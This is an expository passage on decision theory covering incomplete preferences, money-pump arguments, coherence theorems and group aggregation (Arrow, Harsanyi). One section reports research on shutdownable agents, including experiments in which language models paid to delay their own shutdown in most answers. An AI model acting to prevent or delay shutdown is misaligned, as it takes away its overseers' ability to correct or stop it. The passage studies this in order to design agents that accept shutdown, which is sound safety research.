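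The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can predict its own choices. An agent that lacks the knowledge or the foresight may still lose money, but Thornley says we could then blame its ignorance or poor reasoning instead of the gap in its preferences.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this reply into a set of theorems. He was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell. Their *Why Not Subagents* argues that preferential gaps lead an agent to follow dominated strategies unless its parts make contracts with one another. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

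Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then eliminates any option that it considers exactly as good as one already eliminated, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. Bradley proves that this always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids cycles containing a strict preference.

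Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker. The agent may follow a plan that passes the test now only if no other plan that passes now beat it at an earlier stage. His theorems apply to Suzumura-consistent agents who have precise probabilities and face a finite number of plans.

| How the agent chooses | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
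| One choice at a time, by Strong Maximality | Certainty | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss. |
| By picking an acceptable plan afresh at each step, with the tie-breaker | Certainty | It can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. |
| The same | Uncertainty, if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it | A plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable earlier. |
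| By backward induction, without the tie-breaker | Certainty | It may still accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. |
| By backward induction, with the tie-breaker | Certainty or uncertainty, without the restriction on chances | What is acceptable later was also acceptable earlier, so it avoids both. |

The results for uncertainty also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it values a plan by averaging over the ways the plan could turn out.

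The first result doesn't conflict with Gustafsson's forcing pump, because it concerns an agent that considers each offer in isolation. Such an agent would refuse A− because it is worse than the A it already holds. Gustafsson's pump works only against agents that look ahead. The tie-breaker protects these agents because it keeps them from adopting the plan that ends in A−, which is worse than refusing every offer.

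Petersen calls the result under certainty unsurprising, and it follows almost directly from the rule. The extension to uncertainty is more informative, because a rule that works when the agent knows every outcome could easily fail when outcomes depend on chance. The theorems show that an agent can keep its preferential gaps and avoid every sure loss, but they leave open whether an agent with such gaps would choose by this rule.

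Following the rule might gradually close the gaps in an agent's preferences. Petersen argues that this does not happen if the agent knows its decision problem from the start. Once a mule that cannot rank hay and water starts walking towards one of them, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the other.

Unexpected offers complicate this. Suppose the person swaps A for B and only then learns that A− is on offer. Because they remember giving up A, they must refuse A− and keep B, although they have no preference between B and A−. For decision problems without chance events, Petersen proves that the person can still choose among at least as many options as there are comparability classes, which are groups of options that are all comparable with each other but not with anything outside the group. This result requires comparability to be transitive, which it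 usually isn't for ordinary people in cases like the holidays. A beach holiday with an extra $5,000 is comparable with both the plain beach holiday and the skiing one, but those two are not comparable with each other.

### Should the past matter?

Resolute choice means sticking to a plan that one would not otherwise follow. Gustafsson examines six versions of it. In one, the agent follows the plan against its present preferences, and he considers doing so irrational. In another, the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, and he thinks this suggests that the original preferences were at fault. In a third, the plan leaves the agent unable to do anything else, but people plainly can abandon their plans.

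In two more versions, the agent cares about keeping to its plan or about not being pumped. For instance, an agent might prefer A− to B but prefer B to "A− when I could have had A". Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about either for its own sake. Mark Machina had defended such preferences with the example of a mother who has one treat for two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child, but once the coin has landed she doesn't want to toss again, so the past seems to matter. Gustafsson replies that she values a fair distribution, which is part of the outcome, whereas the lost chance of a free voucher is only a sunk cost.

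The sixth version, from Rabinowicz, is closest to Thornley's policy. The agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson accepts that this never requires acting against a preference, but he sees nothing irrational about abandoning the plan either. At offer 4 the agent must choose between A and B−. The agent planned to avoid B− because it could have had B, but B is no longer available. Taking B− may show that refusing B was a mistake, but he thinks this gives the agent no reason to avoid B− now.

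One answer is that the agent only has to be disposed not to take B−, and to know this. It need not regard taking B− as irrational. Gustafsson grants that rational choice may depend on what an agent believes it will do later, and an agent that is certain it would keep A has no reason to fear offer 4. He could reply that the principle of caution applies whatever the agent believes. But if someone had good reason to expect to keep B in the simple pump, and then took A−, their first swap looks more like a reasonable choice based on a wrong prediction than an irrational one. This is probably the weakest step in his argument.

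Another answer is that preferences do not fully determine which choices are permissible. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses a series of choices involving a scuba holiday and a safari that the agent cannot compare. He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over time, and that the relation between preference and permission is more complicated than decision theorists usually assume. If so, the agent at offer 4 can be wrong to take B− despite having no preference between A and B−. Gustafsson would need an argument for separability that did not already assume this is impossible.

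The dispute also matters less for predicting how agents will behave. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires completeness, while Thornley is asking whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. Such an agent has a practical reason to adopt the policy, since it prevents losses and never requires the agent to act against a preference. But the agent has to remember what it turned down, and could fall for the simple pump if it lost that record.

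Gustafsson's argument for transitivity, his money-pump argument for independence and his nearly pump-like argument for continuity all use completeness as a premise. If the argument for completeness fails, none of them establishes its axiom for an agent whose preferences may be incomplete.

### What the standard theorems prove

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to argue that an advanced AI system will maximise expected utility because otherwise it would follow dominated strategies. Thornley replies that no theorem shows that every agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The theorems people usually cite prove other things.

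| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation. | They do not mention dominated strategies, and they assume completeness. |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can offer an agent a set of bets that guarantees a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability. | They constrain beliefs, not preferences. |
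| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities. | It also concerns only beliefs. |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no circumstance. | It assumes complete and transitive preferences. |

Peter Hammond's theorem in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* comes closer because it derives expected utility from how an agent chooses in decision trees. One premise is that an agent's choice at any point in a tree doesn't depend on how it got there. Anything in the past that ought to matter, such as regret, must count as part of the consequences. An agent that follows Thornley's policy violates this premise, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

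One commenter on Thornley's post objected that his definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow, since every theorem has assumptions and an informal summary may leave some out. As an example, the commenter offered a small theorem about an agent that can name the price it would pay, positive or negative, to move from any possible world to any other. If no round trip earns a trader a profit, the agent's preferences cannot form a three-step cycle, because a trader could profit by taking the agent around the cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it excludes only cycles. It also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. The two largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left out an assumption.

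Another commenter proposed, as the missing axiom, that an agent with no ranking of two goods will let a trader swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump. But an agent with no preference between two goods need not accept every swap. Under Thornley's policy, it refuses exactly those swaps that would complete the pump, and under Bewley's assumption of inertia, it would refuse the first swap.

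Other critics say that an agent following such a policy behaves just like one with complete preferences. This is true of any single series of choices, because some utility function will always fit it. But Petersen points out that the same function may not fit the agent's other choices. Suppose an agent would take either A+ or B, but never A, from a menu of all three. An observer could describe it as indifferent between A+ and B. If the next menu contains A+, B and B+, the observer will predict with certainty that the agent will take B+, but an agent with incomplete preferences might still take A+.

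The narrower claims have spread unevenly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Thornley and Petersen in concluding that coherence arguments are weaker than much of the alignment literature presumes. It adds that coherence reveals little about behaviour, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. *Absolutist AI* (2023) cites Gustafsson for the view that agents who violate completeness may, but need not, follow dominated strategies. That is true of his simple pump, but he designed the four-offer pump to fix that weakness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still introduces von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classical coherence theorem. It suggests that selection will remove exploitable inconsistencies, such as those of an agent that pays to trade its way around a cycle. This is a reason to expect agents without cyclic preferences, but preferences without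 cycles can still be incomplete.

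## Whether an agent with several utility functions will complete its preferences

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid sure losses if it chooses carefully, but it might do better without the gaps. If so, it would have a reason to fill them before anyone tried to exploit it. The best-known argument for this conclusion models the agent as a committee.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

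*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. A committee of two could behave the same way if one member always wants pepperoni, the other always wants mushrooms, and the committee accepts a swap only if it leaves neither member worse off. The committee would swap either pizza for one with both toppings.

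Each committee member corresponds to one utility function in a multi-utility representation. Wentworth points out that if there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee reproduces the preferences exactly. Mathematicians call the size of the smallest such committee the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza case.

When the committee has no preference between what it has and an alternative, it keeps what it has, as Bewley's agent does under inertia. A set of utility functions also lacks this rule. Wentworth uses the rule to explain why a financial market can be hard to exploit even though it doesn't maximise any single utility function. Traders accept only exchanges that leave them no worse off, so they never redistribute their wealth spontaneously, and the market as a whole has no preference between two distributions of wealth.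 The market's later behaviour depends on which distribution it happened to reach.

Wentworth suggests that people also behave roughly like committees. One commenter objected that this may mean only that people's preferences are incomplete and free of cycles, which isn't evidence that the mind has separate parts. Wentworth replied with a conjecture about evolution, that small changes to a real committee produce another committee, which still avoids cycles, while small changes to most other designs would introduce them. He also left open whether the argument extends to uncertain options. The multi-utility theorem covers lotteries, but it assumes independence and doesn't derive it from the fact that nobody can exploit the agent.

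### Filling the gaps by contract

Wentworth later decided that he had overlooked contracts between the members. In *Why Not Subagents*, he and Lorell imagine two people, David and John, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom (A) | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni (A+) | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy (B) | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

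Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and someone offers those swaps in that order, they keep the mushroom, although making both swaps would have got them pepperoni. This is the reverse of the simple money pump, because they miss an improvement instead of suffering a loss.

Before any offers arrive, John and David could agree that John will allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David will allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they would then rank all five toppings, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

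David might refuse these terms if the swap that hurts him were more likely. Suppose they will get only one offer. There is a 10 percent chance that they will have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and a 40 percent chance that they will have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. David would gain two units of utility in the first case and lose one in the second, so the contract would lower his utility by 0.2 units on average.

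Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, while David gives up his with probability one quarter. Each swap then has a 10 percent chance. The chance of anchovy stays the same, the chance of mushroom falls by 10 percentage points, and the chance of pepperoni rises by 10. David and John each gain 0.1 in expected utility.

The same method works whenever an agent prefers A+ to A but ranks neither against B, which is the pattern the small-improvement test detects. Swaps from A to B make B more frequent and swaps from B to A+ make it less frequent, so some combination of the two leaves its frequency unchanged. The contract may still leave some gaps. If David keeps his veto, the pair still don't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but they now rank both above mushroom, so a utility function can assign the two equal utility. Wentworth and Lorell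 conclude that an agent has an incentive to keep changing its preferences until some utility function fits them. If the agent's preferences have many gaps, its members must also bargain over how to fill them.

The argument implies that anyone who could design such contracts for real markets could charge a fee for doing so. Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximiser. If they are right, either this opportunity has gone unused or the contracts are hard to write.

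David and John also behave rather oddly, because they consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they vote on a swap. Wentworth and Lorell think this makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences in advance. If the members look ahead while trading, they will value a pizza partly for what they can later exchange it for. That value changes as time runs out or they get news, so the contract would have to specify a policy rather than a fixed ranking. The members must also agree about which offers are likely. If John expected no offers of pepperoni, he would see no reason to give up his veto.

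### Thornley's reply

Thornley replied that the pair miss out on pepperoni because of how they vote, not because their preferences are incomplete. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule compares whole series of trades. If it knows that both swaps will be available, it can see that keeping mushroom is worse than ending up with pepperoni, so it makes at least the first swap. It finishes with anchovy or pepperoni, so a contract could not shift any more probability away from mushroom. An agent that doesn't foresee the second swap may finish with mushroom, but it won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

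Wentworth answered that an agent may look ahead and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley responded by treating the first swap as a lottery. Suppose an agent scores options on two scales and gives the first a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. It has A and can swap it for B. There is a 50 percent chance that it will then be able to swap B for A+, and a 20 percent chance that it would make that swap if it could. The first swap therefore gives it a 10 percent chance of A+ and a 90 percent chance of B.

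| Option | Scores | Total at weight 0.4 | Total at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 10) | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| A+ | (0, 11) | 6.60 | 4.40 |
| B | (10, 0) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 10% A+, 90% B | (9, 1.1) | 4.26 | 5.84 |

The lottery scores lower than A at one end of the range and higher at the other, so the two are incomparable and keeping A is not dominated. This would hold even if the agent were certain to accept A+, because an even chance between A+ and B scores only 5.3 at a weight of 0.4. The agent has to make the first swap only if it can give itself at least a 77 percent chance of A+.

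Preferring one option to another because it can turn out better and can never turn out worse leads to cyclic preferences, as in the case of opaque sweetening. This answers the objection that swapping has this advantage over keeping A.

An agent that settles its gaps at random faces a more serious problem. Suppose it keeps A half the time and otherwise swaps A for B, and then accepts one in five offers of A+. It ends up with A 50 percent of the time, A+ 5 percent and B 45 percent. If it instead swapped 90 percent of the time and always accepted A+, it would end up with A 10 percent of the time, A+ 45 percent and B 45 percent. The chance of B is the same, but 40 percentage points of probability have moved from A to A+, just as probability moved from mushroom to pepperoni under the contract.

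The Caprice Rule doesn't prevent this waste if the agent applies it only to definite plans. The agent can keep A, swap and accept A+ if possible, or swap and keep B. None of these plans is better than another, so the agent may pick among them at random. To avoid the waste, it must also compare random mixtures of plans, which rules out sometimes keeping A and sometimes refusing A+ in the same problem. This requires the agent to coordinate its choices, but not to rank A and B, and it may still choose B over A+ in some other problem.

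### When a designer sets the preferences

The contract argument is more convincing when a designer who can look ahead chooses the preferences of an agent that cannot. Thornley accepts this, but adds that filling a gap between A and B helps only if some trades are more likely than others. Suppose the agent first chooses between A and B. In one series of offers, it can reach A+ only by choosing B, and in another it can reach B+ only by choosing A. If the two series are equally likely, the agent makes the wrong first choice half the time whether it always chooses A or always chooses B. If the first series has a 60 percent chance, an agent that always chooses B is wrong 40 percent of the time. To do better, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and the agent could then avoid dominated plans without filling the gap.

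Wentworth suspects that such examples work only because they contain so few trades. He also noticed that the agents in them never prefer to keep their gaps, which Thornley concedes is a limitation. Agents usually have a reason to protect their strict preferences, because losing one would lead to choices they now disprefer. But if an agent replaces a gap between A and B with a preference for A, it will choose A, which its original preferences already allowed. Thornley's reply therefore shows that an agent need not fill its gaps, but not that it will keep them. A designer who wants the gaps to last may have to train the agent to preserve them.

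### Agents that accept being switched off

Thornley wants to use such gaps to design artificial agents that let people switch them off. In 2024 he proved a theorem about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the theorem's assumptions, which include transitivity, looking ahead, and not caring about interference with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent prevents the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. An agent with complete preferences leaves the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent, and any small improvement in what it could achieve by running longer would end that indifference.

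A preferential gap can persist even when one of the options is improved. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until shutdown. Such an agent might prefer earning more money to earning less when comparing two one-hour runs or two two-hour runs, but no amount of money would make it prefer a two-hour run to a one-hour run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, so it won't pay to delay shutdown.

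*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trains such agents with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. This encourages it to pick lengths at random and do its best within each. The paper tests the reward on simple agents that collect coins in a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests it on neural networks, in grids with a button that delays shutdown. On unseen grids, two kinds of agent trained with this reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness between lengths, where 1 is an even split. Conventionally trained agents scored 0. Both kinds trained with the reward collected 74 percent of the coin value available in the time they chose, compared with 67 and 64 percent for the conventional agents.

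Cullen and colleagues also trained four language models on 2,048 written choices about when to shut down and how well to do a task. They then tested whether the models would accept lower scores on the task to make a late shutdown more likely. In one question, a model has a 65 percent chance of shutting down early with a score of 3 and a 35 percent chance of shutting down late with a score of 9. It can change the chances to 25 and 75 percent, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. Thornley's ideal agent would decline because the score is lower whether shutdown comes early or late, even though the expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5.

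The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports reruns of the language model experiments, because the first results were partly due to the order of the options. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model paid to delay shutdown, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Main test: conventional reward | Main test: new reward | Small gains: conventional reward | Small gains: new reward |
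|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

The new reward made every model less willing to pay, but on the main test all four still paid in about two thirds or more of their answers. The models paid in only 3 to 8 percent of answers when paying also lowered the expected score, so the change was not just added noise. These are single written choices, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for long periods.

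Thorstad objects that indifference to length can make an agent give up large gains. An agent trained this way chooses the short run half the time, however many more coins it could collect by pressing the delay button. The 74 percent figure doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad also doubts that incomplete preferences are necessary. An agent might comply with a shutdown request because it cared about human wishes or took the request as a sign of danger. Thornley intends his proposal as a safeguard in case agents turn out not to care about human wishes.

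Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's preferences complete and give obedience lexicographic priority over its tasks, because no finite bonus for obeying would always outweigh what the agent could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but an agent that could finish three by disobeying might gain 30. An infinite bonus would erase all differences in value between tasks. Obedience includes staying on when nobody has asked the agent to shut down.

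An agent may not learn this priority from people's choices. If the data don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the agent will learn whichever preference is more common and apply it in every case. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the priority in, but leave the method to future work. They acknowledge that under such priorities a tiny risk can outweigh every lower-priority consideration, so a rule against killing might stop an agent from ever driving a car, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone. But they think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this problem.

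## Ranking outcomes for a group

In the Pareto ranking, a group weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every member does. For example, if John and David share a pizza and each can veto a swap, they rank one topping above another only when neither objects. If each member has a utility function, those functions together form a multi-utility representation of the group's ranking. Because the functions belong to different people, the group leaves two options unranked when its members disagree about them, even if no member is undecided.

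The Pareto ranking leaves most contested choices unresolved. For example, a group using it cannot rank a change that raises Ann's utility by 100 and lowers Bob's by 1 against no change.

The group can still rank some gambles. Suppose Ann and Bob are offered a coin toss between (+3, −2) and (−2, +3). The group does not rank either change against the status quo, but the toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 for each of them, so both prefer it to the status quo, and so does the group. The group therefore violates Negative Dominance, as Mira did with her matchsticks and marbles. Its preference is easier to explain than hers, because each member prefers one of the two changes to the status quo.

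### Arrow's theorem

If a group votes to get a complete ranking, the majority's preferences may form a cycle. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) noted that majority voting tends to be inconsistent when people are dividing something and each wants the largest share. Suppose three people must split $100. A majority prefers (60, 0, 40) to (50, 50, 0), because the first and third people get more. For the same kind of reason, a majority prefers (0, 40, 60) to (60, 0, 40), and a majority prefers (50, 50, 0) to (0, 40, 60), which completes the cycle.

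In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not confined to majority voting. Consider any rule that turns the members' rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. No such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- If everyone strictly prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the members rank those two options.
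- No member is a dictator, whose ranking the group always adopts.

The second condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives and is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries. The Pareto ranking satisfies all three conditions but is incomplete.

Replacing the members' rankings with utilities does not remove the impossibility if the group cannot compare those utilities between people. This is a theorem of Sen's from 1970, set out in Baccelli's *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022). Ann's utilities for the concert and the film were 10 and 4, but since her zero and unit are arbitrary, any two numbers would do just as well if the concert's were higher. For two options, her utilities therefore carry no more information than her ranking. A third option would make the ratios between her utility differences informative, but under the second condition the group cannot take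 that option into account when ranking the first two.

Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds if utilities can be compared between people. If the group can tell who is worse off, it can rank options by how the worst-off person fares, a rule called maximin. If it can compare one person's gains with another's losses, it can rank options by the sum of utilities. Both rules satisfy Arrow's other conditions.

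Many social choice theorists now see dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives as a separate way to avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. Baccelli argues that dropping it also introduces some kind of interpersonal comparison. For example, a group could rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and then add them. This treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for everyone.

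### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 reaches a weighted sum of utilities without assuming any comparisons between people. It concerns one group whose members have fixed preferences, so it needs no condition about how the group would rank options if its members changed their minds. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state it as follows. Suppose each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms, including completeness, and so do the group's. Then the group weakly prefers X to Y whenever every member does if and only if its utility function has the form

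u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where the weights θᵢ are zero or more and γ is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If the group also satisfies the full Pareto principle, strictly preferring X when at least one member strictly prefers it and none objects, all the weights can be positive.

A small example shows where the sum comes from. Ann and Bob may each win a prize, and each cares only about their own. The group assigns utility 0 to neither winning, a to only Ann winning, and b to only Bob winning. In one coin toss, either both win or neither does. In a second, either only Ann wins or only Bob does. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of a prize in either toss, so they are indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be too. The second toss has an expected group utility of (a + b)/2, so the first must have the same, and the group's utility for both winning must be a + b.

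The general argument works the same way. The Pareto condition makes the group's utility depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility and the group's in the same proportion. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, since no other function always preserves these averages.

### Why the weights remain open

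The theorem shows that weights exist but gives no way to choose them. With the utilities above, Ann gains 6 from going to the concert instead of the film, and Bob loses 4. The group prefers the concert if Ann's weight is more than two thirds of Bob's, and the film if it is less. A group with either preference satisfies every assumption of the theorem. We learn the weights from the group's preferences, so a group that is still undecided cannot use them to decide.

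The weights also depend on the scales. If we multiply Bob's utilities by ten, we must divide his weight by ten to keep the group's ranking the same. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) point out in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* that we can choose scales on which every positive weight becomes 1. So a group can maximise the unweighted total of its members' utilities without treating them equally.

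Philippe Mongin proved a version in 1994 that does fix the weights, described in *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022). It concerns a rule that takes any list of utility functions and returns a group ranking. If the rule satisfies the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and its rankings satisfy the expected utility axioms, it uses the same weights for every list. If it also treats members alike, the weights are equal. But the ranking depends on the scales of the utility functions. If multiplying Bob's utilities by ten must never change the ranking of outcomes for Ann and Bob, the rule must give all the weight to one of them, which is the dictatorship in Sen's version of Arrow's theorem.

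### Is it a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi read the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem need not be about welfare. The functions in the sum represent preferences over lotteries, and a person's welfare may be some other function of the outcome.

Suppose Ann and Bob each dislike risks to their own welfare and maximise the expected value of its square root. The group adds these utilities with equal weights.

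| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Unequal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

The group satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions and still chooses the outcome with less total welfare. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs the further premise that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is proportional to welfare. One could defend this premise by arguing that amounts of welfare have no meaning apart from the risks people would take for them, but that is a substantial claim about welfare that does not follow from the axioms.

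Another objection, which Peter Diamond raised in 1967, is that the group should not have to satisfy independence. A group may think it equally good whether Ann or Bob receives the only available kidney but prefer to toss a coin, like the mother with one treat for two children. Independence rules out this preference. A defender can reply, as Gustafsson did, that fair treatment is part of the outcome, but then the members' utilities must reflect it too.

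Sen's complaint that utilitarianism is indifferent to how a total is distributed also applies to the two tosses for prizes. Only the toss in which Ann and Bob both win or both lose guarantees equality. But each of them is indifferent between the tosses, so this time the Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent too.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When people differ in both beliefs and values, as in the example of the concert ticket and the rain, a compromise between them can reverse a preference they share. McCarthy and colleagues therefore combine beliefs separately from preferences. Even then, a belief that everyone shares can be misleading. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn that holds a red, a yellow and a blue one. Ann learns only that the ball isn't red, and Bob only that it isn't yellow. Both think there is a 50% chance that it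 is blue, but anyone with both pieces of information would know that it is blue. The Pareto conditions are reasonable for beliefs only when people have shared their information or nobody can obtain it.

### Members who have gaps

Danan and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to members who cannot rank every pair of lotteries. They assume finitely many outcomes and represent each member's preferences, and the group's, by a convex set of utility functions. They require the group to weakly prefer lottery X to lottery Y whenever every member does. Under a technical condition, the group meets this requirement if and only if every function in its set has the form θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, where each uᵢ comes from member i's set and no weight θᵢ is negative. Harsanyi's single weighted sum thus becomes a family of sums, which may differ in their weights and in the function they use for each member.

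Suppose Ann and Bob are deciding whether to live on the coast or in the city. Ann has complete preferences, while Bob has two utility functions and every weighted average of the two.

| | Ann | Bob's first function | Bob's second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| City | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Coast minus city | +2 | −4 | +3 |

Bob cannot rank the two. Whether the group can depends on which sums it uses.

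| The group's utility functions | Coast minus city | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's plus each of Bob's | −2 to +5 | None |
| Three times Ann's plus each of Bob's | +2 to +9 | Coast |
| Ann's plus the average of Bob's two | +1.5 | Coast |
| All sums with non-negative weights | Positive and negative | None |

The group in the third row has complete preferences over all lotteries, although Bob does not. The fourth row is the Pareto ranking. Danan and colleagues' theorem allows both extremes and many rankings in between, so a group can rank options that some of its members cannot. A group can also be unable to rank options that every member can rank, if it uses a range of weights for people whose own preferences are complete.

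The proof uses the cones from the multi-utility theorem. The group accepts any exchange of lotteries that every member accepts, so the group's cone contains the overlap of the members' cones. Any utility function that is non-negative on this overlap is a sum of functions that are each non-negative on one member's cone, or a limit of such sums. The technical condition ensures that these limits are also such sums. The members' sets can be chosen to meet this condition if each person's preferences need only finitely many functions, or if the members agree firmly enough about at least one pair of lotteries.

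If the group has to respect only unanimous indifference, it may count one of Bob's utility functions in favour of an option and another against it.

Weights and utilities can also be linked. Suppose the group uses two functions. The first puts three quarters of the weight on Ann and one quarter on Bob's first function, and the second puts one quarter on Ann and three quarters on Bob's second function. The coast scores higher than the city by 0.5 on the group's first function and by 2.75 on its second, so the group ranks the coast above the city. If we treated the weights and Bob's functions as independent, we would also have to pair the larger weight on Bob with his first function. The city would then score higher by 2.5, and the group could no longer rank the two. Beliefs and tastes were linked in the same way for the two people Seidenfeld and colleagues considered.

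### A rule for every group

A group can get a complete ranking by averaging Bob's two utility functions. But Danan proves that if a rule for members with incomplete preferences satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, respects unanimous indifference, and always produces a complete ranking that obeys the independence axiom, it must make the group indifferent between all options.

The coast has an advantage of 2 for Ann and between −4 and 3 for Bob. The argument first widens these ranges to between −2 and 2 for Ann and between −4 and 4 for Bob. The case for the coast is then exactly as strong as the case for the city, so a group with a complete ranking must be indifferent. Danan shows that under the other conditions, narrowing the ranges again cannot turn this indifference into a strict preference. The group is therefore indifferent in the original case too, and the same reasoning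 applies to any pair.

One solution is to give up completeness. The rule then has a fixed set of weights, and the group weakly prefers X to Y only if X has at least as high a total for every choice of weights in the set and every choice of the members' functions. Allowing all possible weights gives the Pareto ranking. Another solution is to give up the independence axiom and evaluate each option by its lowest total, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent did with probabilities. Danan also considers having the group follow the incomplete ranking and use the complete one only when the incomplete one doesn't rank the options. This always produces a decision, but the complete ranking depends on the zero points of people's utilities as well as their units, so it requires more comparisons between people.

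### Without continuity

McCarthy and colleagues drop continuity as well as completeness and allow a group to have infinitely many members, as it would if society had no last generation. In one example, a person finds love and fame only roughly comparable and cares about money only as a tie-breaker. Representing these preferences requires a set of vectors, as it did for the job-seeker with a sick child. The vectors can be written as the rows of a table, which then serves as a single utility.

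If everyone's preferences satisfy independence and the group respects a series of Pareto conditions, the group's utility is again the sum of the members' utilities. With infinitely many members, the sum may not be defined, but the contributions of any finite number of them still add up separately. If each lottery involves only finitely many people who might exist, the whole sum is defined.

Danan and colleagues use only the conditions about indifference and weak preference. McCarthy and colleagues add one for strict preference and a new one for gaps. The new condition implies that if Bob cannot rank two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, the group cannot rank them either. This rules out the group that averages Bob's functions. Whether that is desirable depends on why Bob has a gap. If he hasn't made up his mind, the others might reasonably decide for him, but if the options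 are incomparable for him, a group ranking would reflect nobody's view.

These results also involve no comparison of utilities between people, so the members' tables can be rescaled as freely as Ann's and Bob's numbers. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* instead assumes interpersonal comparisons. It needs none of the expected utility axioms and allows some or even all goods to be incomparable.

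### Building a group ranking from pairs

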